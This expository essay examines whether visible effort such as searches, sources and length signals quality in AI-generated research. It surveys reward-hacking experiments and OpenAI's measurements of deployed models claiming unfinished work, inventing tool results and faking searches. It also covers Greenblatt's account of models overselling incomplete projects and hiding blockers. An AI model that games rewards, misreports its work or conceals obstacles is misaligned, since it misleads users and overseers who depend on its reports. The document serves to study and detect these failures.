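The studies of agents' logs only counted calls, sources and revisions. In other experiments, developers rewarded models for these, usually to get a model to use its tools more, waste fewer calls or answer more completely. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether visible effort still indicates quality once a model is rewarded for showing it.

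### How training turns a correlation into a target

Suppose a research system's better reports tend to involve more searches, and its developer adds a bonus for searching during reinforcement learning. The model used to search more when searching led to better answers, but with the bonus, a search earns reward even if it finds nothing.

Four of the teams below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method in which the model attempts each question several times. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at that question from the attempt's own reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. In a hypothetical example, a model makes eight attempts at a question, searches in two of them, and gets all eight wrong. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for searching. The two attempts with a search score +1.73 and the other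 six score −0.58, so training makes searching more likely even though it didn't help.

A smaller bonus, such as 0.05, would produce the same two scores because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The bonus matters less when some attempts are right and others wrong, because the reward for correctness then dominates. But if a developer can't score correctness, every group of attempts is like the one in the example.

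A model can learn to game a reward in this way without intending to deceive anyone, since training strengthens whatever came before the reward, even behavior that did not help earn it. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Effective Agentic Visual*, study models that can call tools to inspect an image. On some questions, success depends on how well the model reasons and hardly at all on what the tool returns. Training still rewards the tool calls made during successful attempts, so the model learns to make more useless calls.

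A proxy for quality can also pass a test before training and fail afterwards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that high-scoring outputs tend to be good early in training. Strong optimisation then leads the model to produce outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from, and the score comes to depend mostly on superficial features.

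### Rewards for using tools

#### Calls that the agent ignores

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, use the term tool-call hacking for an agent that earns high reward while its reasoning does not depend on what its tools return. They studied agents that look up information, for which developers commonly use this reward:

*R* = *λR*<sub>format</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*R*<sub>answer</sub>

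*R*<sub>format</sub> checks that the agent writes its reasoning and tool calls in the required form, *R*<sub>answer</sub> checks the final answer, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Neither checks whether the agent used what it found. An agent that already knows the answer or guesses it correctly can run a well-formed search, ignore the results, and still earn full reward.

Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with this kind of reward and a larger set of tools. Web searches then made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and only 3.2% opened a page. The retrained agent was 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the original on five of seven sets of questions, even though it had more sources.

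This narrow choice of tools is not strong evidence of hacking on its own, because web search may simply have been the most useful tool. A second test is more telling. Ma and colleagues replaced what a tool returned with the single word "content", and DeepResearcher often carried on as if it had found the information it wanted. They describe this as a consistent pattern but illustrate it with one step and don't say how often it happened. (Their remedy adds rewards for citing retrieved evidence and for responding when that evidence changes.)

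If one of the pension fund's eight systems behaved like this, its log would show ordinary searches with real results. The fund could count ninety of them and not realise that the report would have been the same without them.

#### Too many searches or too few

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of rewarding tool use when training an AI judge. The judge picked the better of two long answers and could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before deciding. It received a reward of 1 for the right verdict and, in some versions, a bonus of 0.5 for choosing a suitable tool.

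| Verdict | Choice of tool | No bonus | Bonus always paid | Bonus only if the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Suitable | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right | Unsuitable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Suitable | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | Unsuitable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a bonus, the judge avoided using its tools, wrote less and was noticeably less accurate. When it received the bonus whether or not its verdict was correct, it searched excessively, both in training and in later tests. Hu and colleagues avoided both problems by giving the bonus only for correct verdicts. Doubling that bonus did not significantly change accuracy.

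The two bonus schemes differ only when the judge chooses a suitable tool and then reaches the wrong verdict. A bonus of 0.5 in that case was enough to make the judge search too much, although it was meant to reward the choice of tool, not the number of calls.

#### Full marks for making no calls

Developers may also want to discourage unnecessary tool calls. *S1-VL* (2026), from ScienceOne AI, describes a model that answers questions about scientific images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. Its original reward gave a weight of 0.5 to a correct answer, 0.3 to consistency and 0.2 to efficient tool use. The model got full marks for efficiency for making at most one call and lost marks for each further call, and it learned never to use the tool.

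The consistency mark made this worse. Half of it depended on whether the last cropped image contained enough information to answer the question, and a model that cropped nothing couldn't fail that check. A correct and consistent answer therefore earned 1.0 without a tool call. With one call, the same answer could still earn 1.0, but it earned only 0.85 if the crop didn't contain enough information.

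ScienceOne AI then cut the weight on efficiency to 0.1, gave no efficiency marks for making no tool calls, and added a bonus of 0.1 for making at least one. The model no longer stopped using its tool under the new formula, which gives a correct and consistent answer 0.8 with no calls, 1.0 with one good call and 0.9 with eight.

The new formula also has a weakness, because it adds 0.2 to the reward for making one call even when the model could answer the question just by looking at the image. ScienceOne AI wanted the model to learn when image operations are necessary, but this part of the reward does not depend on whether they are.

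#### Code with nothing in it

In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model that could write and run code while answering questions about images. Without a bonus for using code, the model wrote a few buggy programs early in training, then stopped using it and answered directly. With a bonus, it began to write programs that worked. As training continued, however, it settled into writing exactly one block of code per question, and the block typically contained only placeholder comments.

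At that stage, every answer would have had the same number of code blocks. Early in training, the count might have been informative because the model was writing real programs. A developer who tested the proxy then could have concluded that it was safe to reward.

Targeting the bonus more carefully may not help. Cui and colleagues report that when developers reward tool calls according to an estimate of how much a tool would help on each question, models can end up calling tools almost never or almost always. Neither habit improves their judgement of when a call is useful.

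### Rewards for length and completeness

Models trained on human preferences learned to exploit length before they had tools to call. Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey describes exploiting surface features, including verbosity, as the most common form of reward hacking. If people slightly favour longer answers, a grader trained on their choices will too, and it is easier for a model to lengthen an answer than to improve its reasoning.

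A rubric is a list of criteria for answering one question, such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. An AI verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and this kind of scoring should be harder to exploit than a general impression. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each criterion had a weight, and the reward was the share of the total weight that belonged to criteria the verifier marked as met.

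#### When the verifier is too generous

Mahmoud and colleagues did two training runs each in medicine and science, one with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. They also had a panel of three leading models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed with it on 92% in both subjects.

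Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Run | New credits that the panel rejected | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
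| Science, weak verifier | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Science, strong verifier | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel unanimously considered nearly two thirds of the newly credited criteria unmet. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

The 65% applies only to new credits, so it doesn't mean that most of the reward was undeserved. The panel's own score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before falling to 0.36, so training did improve the answers. But they stopped improving about halfway through, while the weak verifier's score kept rising. The model's score on HealthBench, an outside medical test, also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.316.

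The verifiers mostly made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers:

- They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.
- They credited a statement that the answer only implied.
- They accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required.

The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

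#### When the rubric leaves things out

A better verifier solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong verifier and had the panel compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The table gives the judges' average ratings without the rubrics, on a seven-point scale.

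| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that it's much easier to list what a good answer should contain than everything that could be wrong with it. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

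Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers to the same question at eight stages of training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to make more claims (0.44), including more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met, so these answers tended to contain more errors because they made more claims.

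Among answers to the same question, those that met more criteria contained more incorrect claims. Pooling the questions hid this pattern, and answers that met more criteria then seemed to contain no more incorrect claims, or fewer. Mahmoud and colleagues' pooled result is an example of Simpson's paradox, since hard questions produced answers that met few criteria and contained many errors.

The judges' preference for the original model is less independent evidence than it seems, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge without those instructions might have rated the trained model higher. The judges were also AI models, and the results don't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights or adding criteria that penalise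 specific faults, which would test that explanation.

A supplier could easily write a similar rubric for market reports that gives points for a population projection, a list of consumer segments, a section on risks and a table of sources. A system trained to score well on it would learn to include all of these in its report on Japan. The fund would receive a thorough-looking report whether or not the estimate for 2050 had improved.

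### Whether models learn to seek the grader's approval

A model that pads its answers may have learned only to pad, or it may have learned to do whatever its grader seems likely to reward. These are hard to tell apart in training because both earn reward, but they have different consequences for using visible effort as a proxy for quality. A habit of padding affects only length, while a model that has learned the more general behavior could start displaying any kind of effort once it learned that graders liked it, even a kind that nobody had rewarded before.

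Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They mention a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have noticed this while the coin stayed there. Similarly, a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves like one that does what its users want, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

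The researchers therefore train a model on invented documents that lead it to believe its grader prefers one thing and its users or developers prefer another. They then measure how often the model does what each prefers.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), uses a programming example to explain why the documents must describe both preferences. If a model learns only that the grader likes a particular way of writing loops and then starts to use it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have assumed that users like it too.

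Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. Later versions sided with the grader more often, so reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened the tendency to seek reward. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't show how strong the tendency is in released models. They also don't show that the model meant to deceive anyone, because following a grader's supposed preference doesn't require hiding anything.

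The study did not test effort specifically, but any publicly recommended proxy would be a poor way to judge a model with this tendency. If the model learned from documents about AI evaluation that graders trust reports with many revisions, it might revise more just so that graders would see the revisions.

### Why the remedies need a way to check answers

Hu and colleagues' remedy, rewarding effort only when the outcome is right, worked well for their judge. *S1-VL* describes a similar rule, under which a wrong answer gets no reward however well the model used its tool. In the earlier example of eight wrong attempts, every attempt would get zero reward under this rule, so the model would not learn to search just to get the bonus.

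Applying the rule requires knowing which outcomes are right. Hu and colleagues knew because they had created the pairs of answers by having a model write the better one with access to a source document and the worse one without it. Nobody can do this for the fund's question.

A developer could have an AI judge decide instead, but the bonus might then do harm. In an invented example, a judge approves 75% of sound reports that show little effort and 60% of poor reports that show a lot. If each approval earns a reward of 1, the sound reports average 0.75 and the poor ones 0.60. If the developer adds a bonus of 0.5 for visible effort whenever the judge approves, the poor reports average 0.90 and the sound ones still average 0.75. Training would then favour the poor reports, even though the judge is right more often than not.

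Another option is to teach the model good tool use before reinforcement learning, instead of rewarding effort. After the bonus failed, Hong and colleagues first trained their model on examples in which stronger models used tools successfully, keeping only those with correct answers and error-free code. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards only for accuracy and format. The model learned to use its tools selectively, and its score on their own test of perception, search and reasoning rose from 22.3% to 28.3%.

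Cui and colleagues also reward only correct answers, but they choose training questions by how much a tool's result changes the model's success rate. They let a model continue from the same point four times with the result and four times without it. If the result raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, they class the question as one on which the tool helps. Training then concentrates on questions where the tool either helps or hurts. The resulting model beat one trained on the same data with ordinary GRPO by up to 6.9 percentage points on their tests.

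Rewarding outcomes alone led Hu and colleagues' judge to put in little effort, but these results suggest that it can work if the model can already use its tools and the training questions require them. Both methods still need known answers to select the examples or questions and to provide the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a way to tell when to stop training without an answer key. They let the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show when to stop. The measure can show when a model has stopped getting closer to meeting the rubric's criteria, but it doesn't cover anything the rubric omits.

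Developers can still train a research system on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them. The system would at least have learned to search in ways that led to correct answers during training. The experiments on tool use included only questions with known answers, so they don't show whether those search habits would carry over to a forecast for 2050. The fund could ask its suppliers whether they rewarded searches, sources or length during training, and whether the reward depended on the answer being correct. If a supplier rewarded sources even when the answer was wrong, the 140 sources in its report would be a poor reason to prefer it.

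## Deployed AI systems and the falling cost of looking diligent

When a bonus for tool calls backfired in an experiment, researchers could change the reward and train again. The same kind of fault reached the public in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. A bug in training had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a December 2025 OpenAI post, reported that this behaviour, which OpenAI named calculator hacking, made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

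The calculation that the model did in its browser may well have been right, but using the browser gave the false impression that an outside source supported the result. Suppose one of the pension fund's eight systems guessed how many elderly people Japan will have in 2050 and how much each will spend, then multiplied the two numbers in its browser. The log would show a web call just before the estimate, and anyone counting calls would count it as research.

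### How often ChatGPT models claimed work they had not done

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI later measured this habit and several related ones in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They sampled about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. Another model checked the last response in each conversation, and the reasoning trace behind it, for specific kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives cases per 100,000 responses. The last column is the rate the researchers forecast for GPT-5.4 without looking at its real conversations.

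| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 | 281.2 |
| Misstates or invents what a tool returned | 65.0 | 206.8 | 198.2 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator as if searching | 11.0 | 35.2 | 1.7 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 | 12.1 |

By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was much rarer than simpler kinds of false reports. About one response in 390 claimed work the model hadn't done, and about one in 480 misreported a tool's results.

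To make the forecasts, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. They concluded that an automated audit of such responses would have exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. But even though the developer could read every reasoning trace, the forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would fake a search in this way was 21 times too low. The researchers attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, and only a little to changes in what users asked.

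These rates probably understate the problem for someone buying research. They are calculated over all responses, including the many in which the model had no reason to open a browser. If, hypothetically, the model used its browser in 5% of responses, 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses would be about one in every 140 responses that used it. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, developers who use the models through their own software, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. These excluded uses include much of the long, many-step work that resembles a market report.

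### Overselling unfinished work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, described examples of such work in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on large, difficult tasks. The models regularly stopped early and said they had finished. They oversold their results and played down problems, mainly on tasks that a program can't easily check.

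The model's reports on unfinished work displayed a lot of effort. They often contained a long list of everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, which made the job look complete but gave little information. The missing parts tended to be the harder ones, where a failure would have been obvious. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so.

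A second AI wasn't a reliable reviewer. It gave a reasonable picture in simple cases if Greenblatt told it to be critical and to distrust existing write-ups. But when a model wrote the instructions for its own reviewer, the review was sometimes much more lenient. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that the model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that kind of cheating. Greenblatt found that reviewers' ratings correlated surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. If that holds more widely, a fund that ranked reports by how thorough they seemed to an AI reviewer could end up favouring the dishonest ones.

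Greenblatt calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking and suspects that it comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader notices a botched step more easily than a missing one, a model gets more reward for silently skipping a step than for doing it badly. On this account, the model has learned habits that earned reward in training, without any plan to deceive. Redwood Research compares these habits to motivated reasoning in people.

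Readers of the post disagreed about that. One thought the post was too generous, because everything in it looked like a model trying as hard as it could to do what training would have rewarded. Another was more worried about ability. This reader argued that developers will notice overselling and may fix it, but could then be left with models that seem well-behaved, can't solve hard problems, and produce answers that look right to people and to the models themselves.

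Greenblatt acknowledges in his post that inability plausibly explains some of what he saw. Some of the early stopping may also be due to the limit on how much text a model can hold at once. Opus 4.5 often finished just before reaching that limit, so it may have learned to wrap up before it was cut off. Opus 4.6 has a limit five times as large and left tasks badly incomplete less often, though it still tended to stop well before the limit.

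But neither explanation accounts for the models' failure to report unfinished work. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. The information was available to the model, but the model had left it out of its report.

### Obstacles that reports leave out

OpenAI found a similar omission in its own tests seven months later. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The release's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this under "Blocker Deception".

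People who judge work by visible effort need to know when a file was missing, because that is often the only fact that would show the effort produced nothing useful. An agent that spends forty steps analysing a spending survey it never managed to open has a longer log than one that gives up and asks for the file.

OpenAI added a few sentences of instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the models can recognise and report an obstacle, which fits Greenblatt's experience of getting an honest answer by asking. The fund could add a similar instruction to its own request and ask each system to list every source it failed to open. A system that has learned to leave out obstacles may also leave some off the list, so the fund would still need to check the list against the log.

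The tests may also make the models look better than they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

### Why case reports don't give a frequency

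Greenblatt's account doesn't give an overall rate of overselling. It comes from one person's projects, which Greenblatt says make overselling more common and easier to notice than ordinary use does. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of very hard task, but Greenblatt didn't know how far that figure would apply to other work. Someone who works closely with a model on routine programming might hardly ever see the problem. On the other hand, an account like this includes only the cases that somebody catches, and many cases will go unnoticed on a task that can't be checked.

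OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT are rates, but they depend on an AI grader that reads the model's reasoning trace. The grader can recognise an invented fact, for example, when the trace shows that the model had no basis for it. Customers don't get the raw trace, so they couldn't make the same count.

Judging whether visible effort is a good or bad sign requires knowing how often long lists and tick marks appear in honest, complete work as well as in false reports. Greenblatt's post doesn't give the rate for honest work, so even a perfect count of false reports wouldn't be enough.

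The case reports also describe particular models at one point in time. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But Greenblatt thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. A forecast of Japan's elderly market in 2050 is one such task.

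### Cover letters before and after language models

People provide better evidence of what happens when a sign of effort becomes easy to produce. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made fluent writing easier for almost everyone at once, including people whose readers had been judging them by it.

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short contracts. A worker can send the same generic letter to fifty employers in a few minutes, but writing one that answers a particular job post used to require reading the post and thinking about it. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to its job, then estimated how much employers valued tailoring before and after such models became available.

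Before language models, employers would pay substantially more for a worker whose application was tailored, but afterwards they would not. This is close to what Spence's theory predicts, because once a language model could tailor a letter in seconds, tailoring one no longer took weaker workers more effort than it took good ones.

Galdin and Silbert also estimated how losing the signal affects hiring. They modeled a market in which workers spend effort on applications and employers infer ability from them, then simulated the same market with written applications that reveal nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often than in the market before language models, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. As a hypothetical example, if the top fifth had been winning 25 of every 100 contracts and the bottom fifth 15, they would now win about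 20 and 17.

The 19% and 14% come from the simulation, not a count of who got hired after 2022, so their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about why people wrote tailored letters. The before-and-after comparison also has a weakness, because language models took over some of freelancers' work and employers may have started to look for different things in the workers they still hired.

Employers on the site could still judge applicants by their price and their ratings from earlier jobs, which a better letter doesn't change. They also find out within weeks whether a worker could do the job, so, unlike the fund, they have a chance to learn that a good letter is no longer much of a signal.

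### Polished writing in scientific papers

The change is more striking in scientific papers. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Science, December 2025), Kusumegi and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers made public before a journal has accepted them) posted to three large online repositories between January 2018 and June 2024. They used a text detector to estimate when each author had started writing with a language model. Authors who started went on to post about 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than comparable authors who didn't.

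Among papers without signs of AI writing, those with more complex prose were more likely to later be published, as an editor might expect if careful scientists also write carefully. But more complex prose went with a lower chance of publication among papers that did show signs of AI writing.

Spence's theory predicts a loss of information rather than a reversal, but a reversal can happen when people with weak work imitate a sign of quality more often than people with good work do. Researchers with thin results may have relied most on the language model, in which case complex prose partly reflected how much of the paper the model had written.

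Another possible explanation is that reviewers may have recognised the style and marked papers down for it, whatever the quality of the research. Publication also depends on the decisions of reviewers and editors, who can disagree, and doesn't measure whether the results are right. Authors also chose whether to use a language model. Many were scientists whose first language isn't English, and their output increased the most. Polish had always been a poor signal of the quality of their work, because unpolished writing reflected their English more than their research.

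The old signal survived in one group, the papers that showed no trace of AI, but this helps readers only if they can identify those papers. An editor who doesn't know how a polished manuscript was written can't tell which group it belongs to, and polish becomes a less reliable sign of quality as more authors use language models. The fund has no equivalent of the first group, because language models wrote all eight of its reports.

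### Peer reviews written by AI

Reviewers use language models too. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated from changes in word frequencies that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, later examined about 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. It classed 21% as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI use in more than half. The two methods measure different things, so the figures don't give a precise rate of growth.

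An AI-written review easily passes a minimum word count, so length no longer helps editors screen out reviewers who barely read the paper.

Liang and colleagues found that the estimated share of AI text was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, in reviews with lower self-reported confidence, and among reviewers who were less likely to reply to authors' responses. All three patterns are what one would expect of people short of time. They also suggest that some signs of engagement were still somewhat informative in 2023 and 2024. Replying to an author's objections took more involvement than producing the first review, although a language model can now write the reply too.

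*The AI Review Lottery* (Latona et al., 2024) used a detector to estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI help. It then compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, one AI-assisted and one not. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted review gave the higher one in 53.4% of pairs. Among papers close to the acceptance threshold, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. The effect on any single score is small, but the results show that AI-assisted reviews changed decisions. The study can't establish whether those reviews were worse, because nobody knows which scores were right.

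Text that takes little effort to produce can also have substance. At ICLR 2025, organisers ran a randomised trial on about 20,000 reviews in which an AI system sent some reviewers private comments on their drafts, such as requests to make a vague criticism specific. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and researchers who didn't know which version they were reading judged them more informative. The reviewers had been assigned the papers, decided which suggestions to accept, and had something to add when prompted for detail. An editor who saw only the word count couldn't have told their reviews from ones that a language model had written alone.

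## Measures of effort that are harder to fake, compared with other signals

The producer has less control over some measures of effort than over word count. The table lists four kinds of evidence the pension fund might have about the work behind a report, from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence of effort | Who controls it | How a system could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own account of what it did | The model | By claiming work it didn't do |
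| Its reasoning trace | The model, and the supplier that decides what to show | By writing text that resembles checking |
| A log from separate software | Whoever runs the tools | By making real calls and ignoring the results |
| A test that alters its evidence or reasoning | The tester | By recognising the test |

A log is independent only if the fund's own software, or a third party's, runs the searches. If the supplier sends the log, the fund has to trust the supplier. Even an accurate log can't rule out tool-call hacking.

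A measure that is hard to fake can still be a poor guide to quality, because a model that struggles after a bad start really does the extra work. Being hard to fake therefore doesn't show that a measure can identify the better of two answers to the same question.

### Auditing reasoning that customers can't see

OpenAI and Anthropic withhold raw reasoning traces but charge for them. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), Google's Gemini also bills for its thinking tokens. The customer therefore gets the token count from a company that earns more when the count is higher. A summary of the trace doesn't help much, because the customer can't tell what the summary leaves out.

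*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a provider could inflate the reasoning length it bills for. The provider could report a false length, or add low-effort filler to the real trace and report the new total accurately. Either would overcharge the customer and make reasoning length useless as a proxy for effort.

A system called CoIn lets a third party audit a trace without reading all of it. The provider splits the trace into blocks and converts each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then combines cryptographic fingerprints of these embeddings into a single value, which it sends to the auditor. Changing any token later would change this value, so the provider is committed to one trace. The auditor requests a random sample of the embeddings and checks them against the value. Small neural networks then estimate whether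 the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn by adding filler to traces from DeepSeek-R1. It detected up to 94.7% of the inflated traces when there were three fake tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when the filler was 10%. The relevance check rejected about 12% of genuine blocks. A separate language model also rejected 36.7% of these blocks, so some real reasoning may have little to do with the final answer.

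CoIn can show that the tokens exist and are on topic, but 30,000 genuine tokens that repeat the same ideas without making progress would also pass its checks. CoIn also needs the provider's cooperation, which a single customer is unlikely to get.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues, who found that longer answers were usually less accurate, proposed measuring how much a model's predictions change inside the model instead of how much it writes. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the last one produces the probabilities for the next token. Applying the same final conversion to an earlier layer shows what the model would have predicted at that point. The deep-thinking ratio uses these predictions in four steps:

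1. For each token in the answer, read the probabilities that every layer gives to the possible next tokens.
2. Measure the distance between each layer's probabilities and the final layer's.
3. Find the first layer at which this distance is no more than 0.5. The token settles there.
4. Count the tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers, and divide by the total number of tokens.

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

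*D* = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − *H*(*p*)/2 − *H*(*q*)/2

Here *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities, and *H* is entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. Measured in bits, *D* is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a model with 36 layers, a token counts as deep-thinking if it settles at layer 31 or later. If 300 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are deep-thinking, the ratio is 0.3.

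In one example, common words such as "and" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. Padding an answer with stock phrases should therefore make it longer but lower the ratio.

Across 32 pairings of models and question sets, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687. The average was 0.605 for self-certainty, a confidence measure that is higher when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens, and 0.594 for preferring shorter answers. Each correlation was calculated from five group averages, so these figures greatly overstate how well the measures work on individual answers.

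The ratio's correlation was negative in two of the 32 cases, both on the 2024 AIME maths competition: −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B. On the 2025 competition, the Qwen model's correlation was 0.855. The meaning of late settling is unlikely to have reversed between two years of the same competition, so the individual correlations are probably very noisy.

The ratio's lead over length also depends on GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, the one case in which longer answers were often better. Without those four results, preferring shorter answers has an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the ratio. The ratio's main advantage in these data is that it still worked at low effort, where preferring shorter answers failed.

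No independent team appears to have confirmed the link with accuracy. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, applied the idea to three other models and judged that it flags too many tokens to be informative alone. They tested whether the flagged tokens included those most closely related to the right answer, but did not test whether answers with a higher ratio were more often right. Their definition is also stricter, because a token's prediction must stay close to the final one after it settles. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) likewise found that tokens settle late in most of the six models it examined.

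Computing the ratio requires access to every layer, so outsiders can do it only for models whose weights are public. The supplier of a closed system could compute and report the ratio, but the fund would again be relying on the supplier's word.

Another alternative to counting tokens is to measure the structure of the reasoning. Berdoz and colleagues turned reasoning traces on logic puzzles into networks of claims and measured how much the reasoning concentrated on a few of them. More concentrated reasoning contained a larger share of true claims. But calculating the concentration requires knowing how many claims are needed to state the correct solution, which nobody knows for a forecast of a market in 2050.

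### Testing what the answer depended on

A dependence test changes an input that a system used and checks whether its answer changes. Suppose a report multiplies a projection of 40 million elderly people by a spending figure. If a tester reruns the analysis with a projection of 30 million, the estimate should fall by a quarter. If the estimate doesn't change, the projection played no part in it. The tester should also rerun the analysis several times with the original projection, because estimates may vary between runs even when the inputs are the same.

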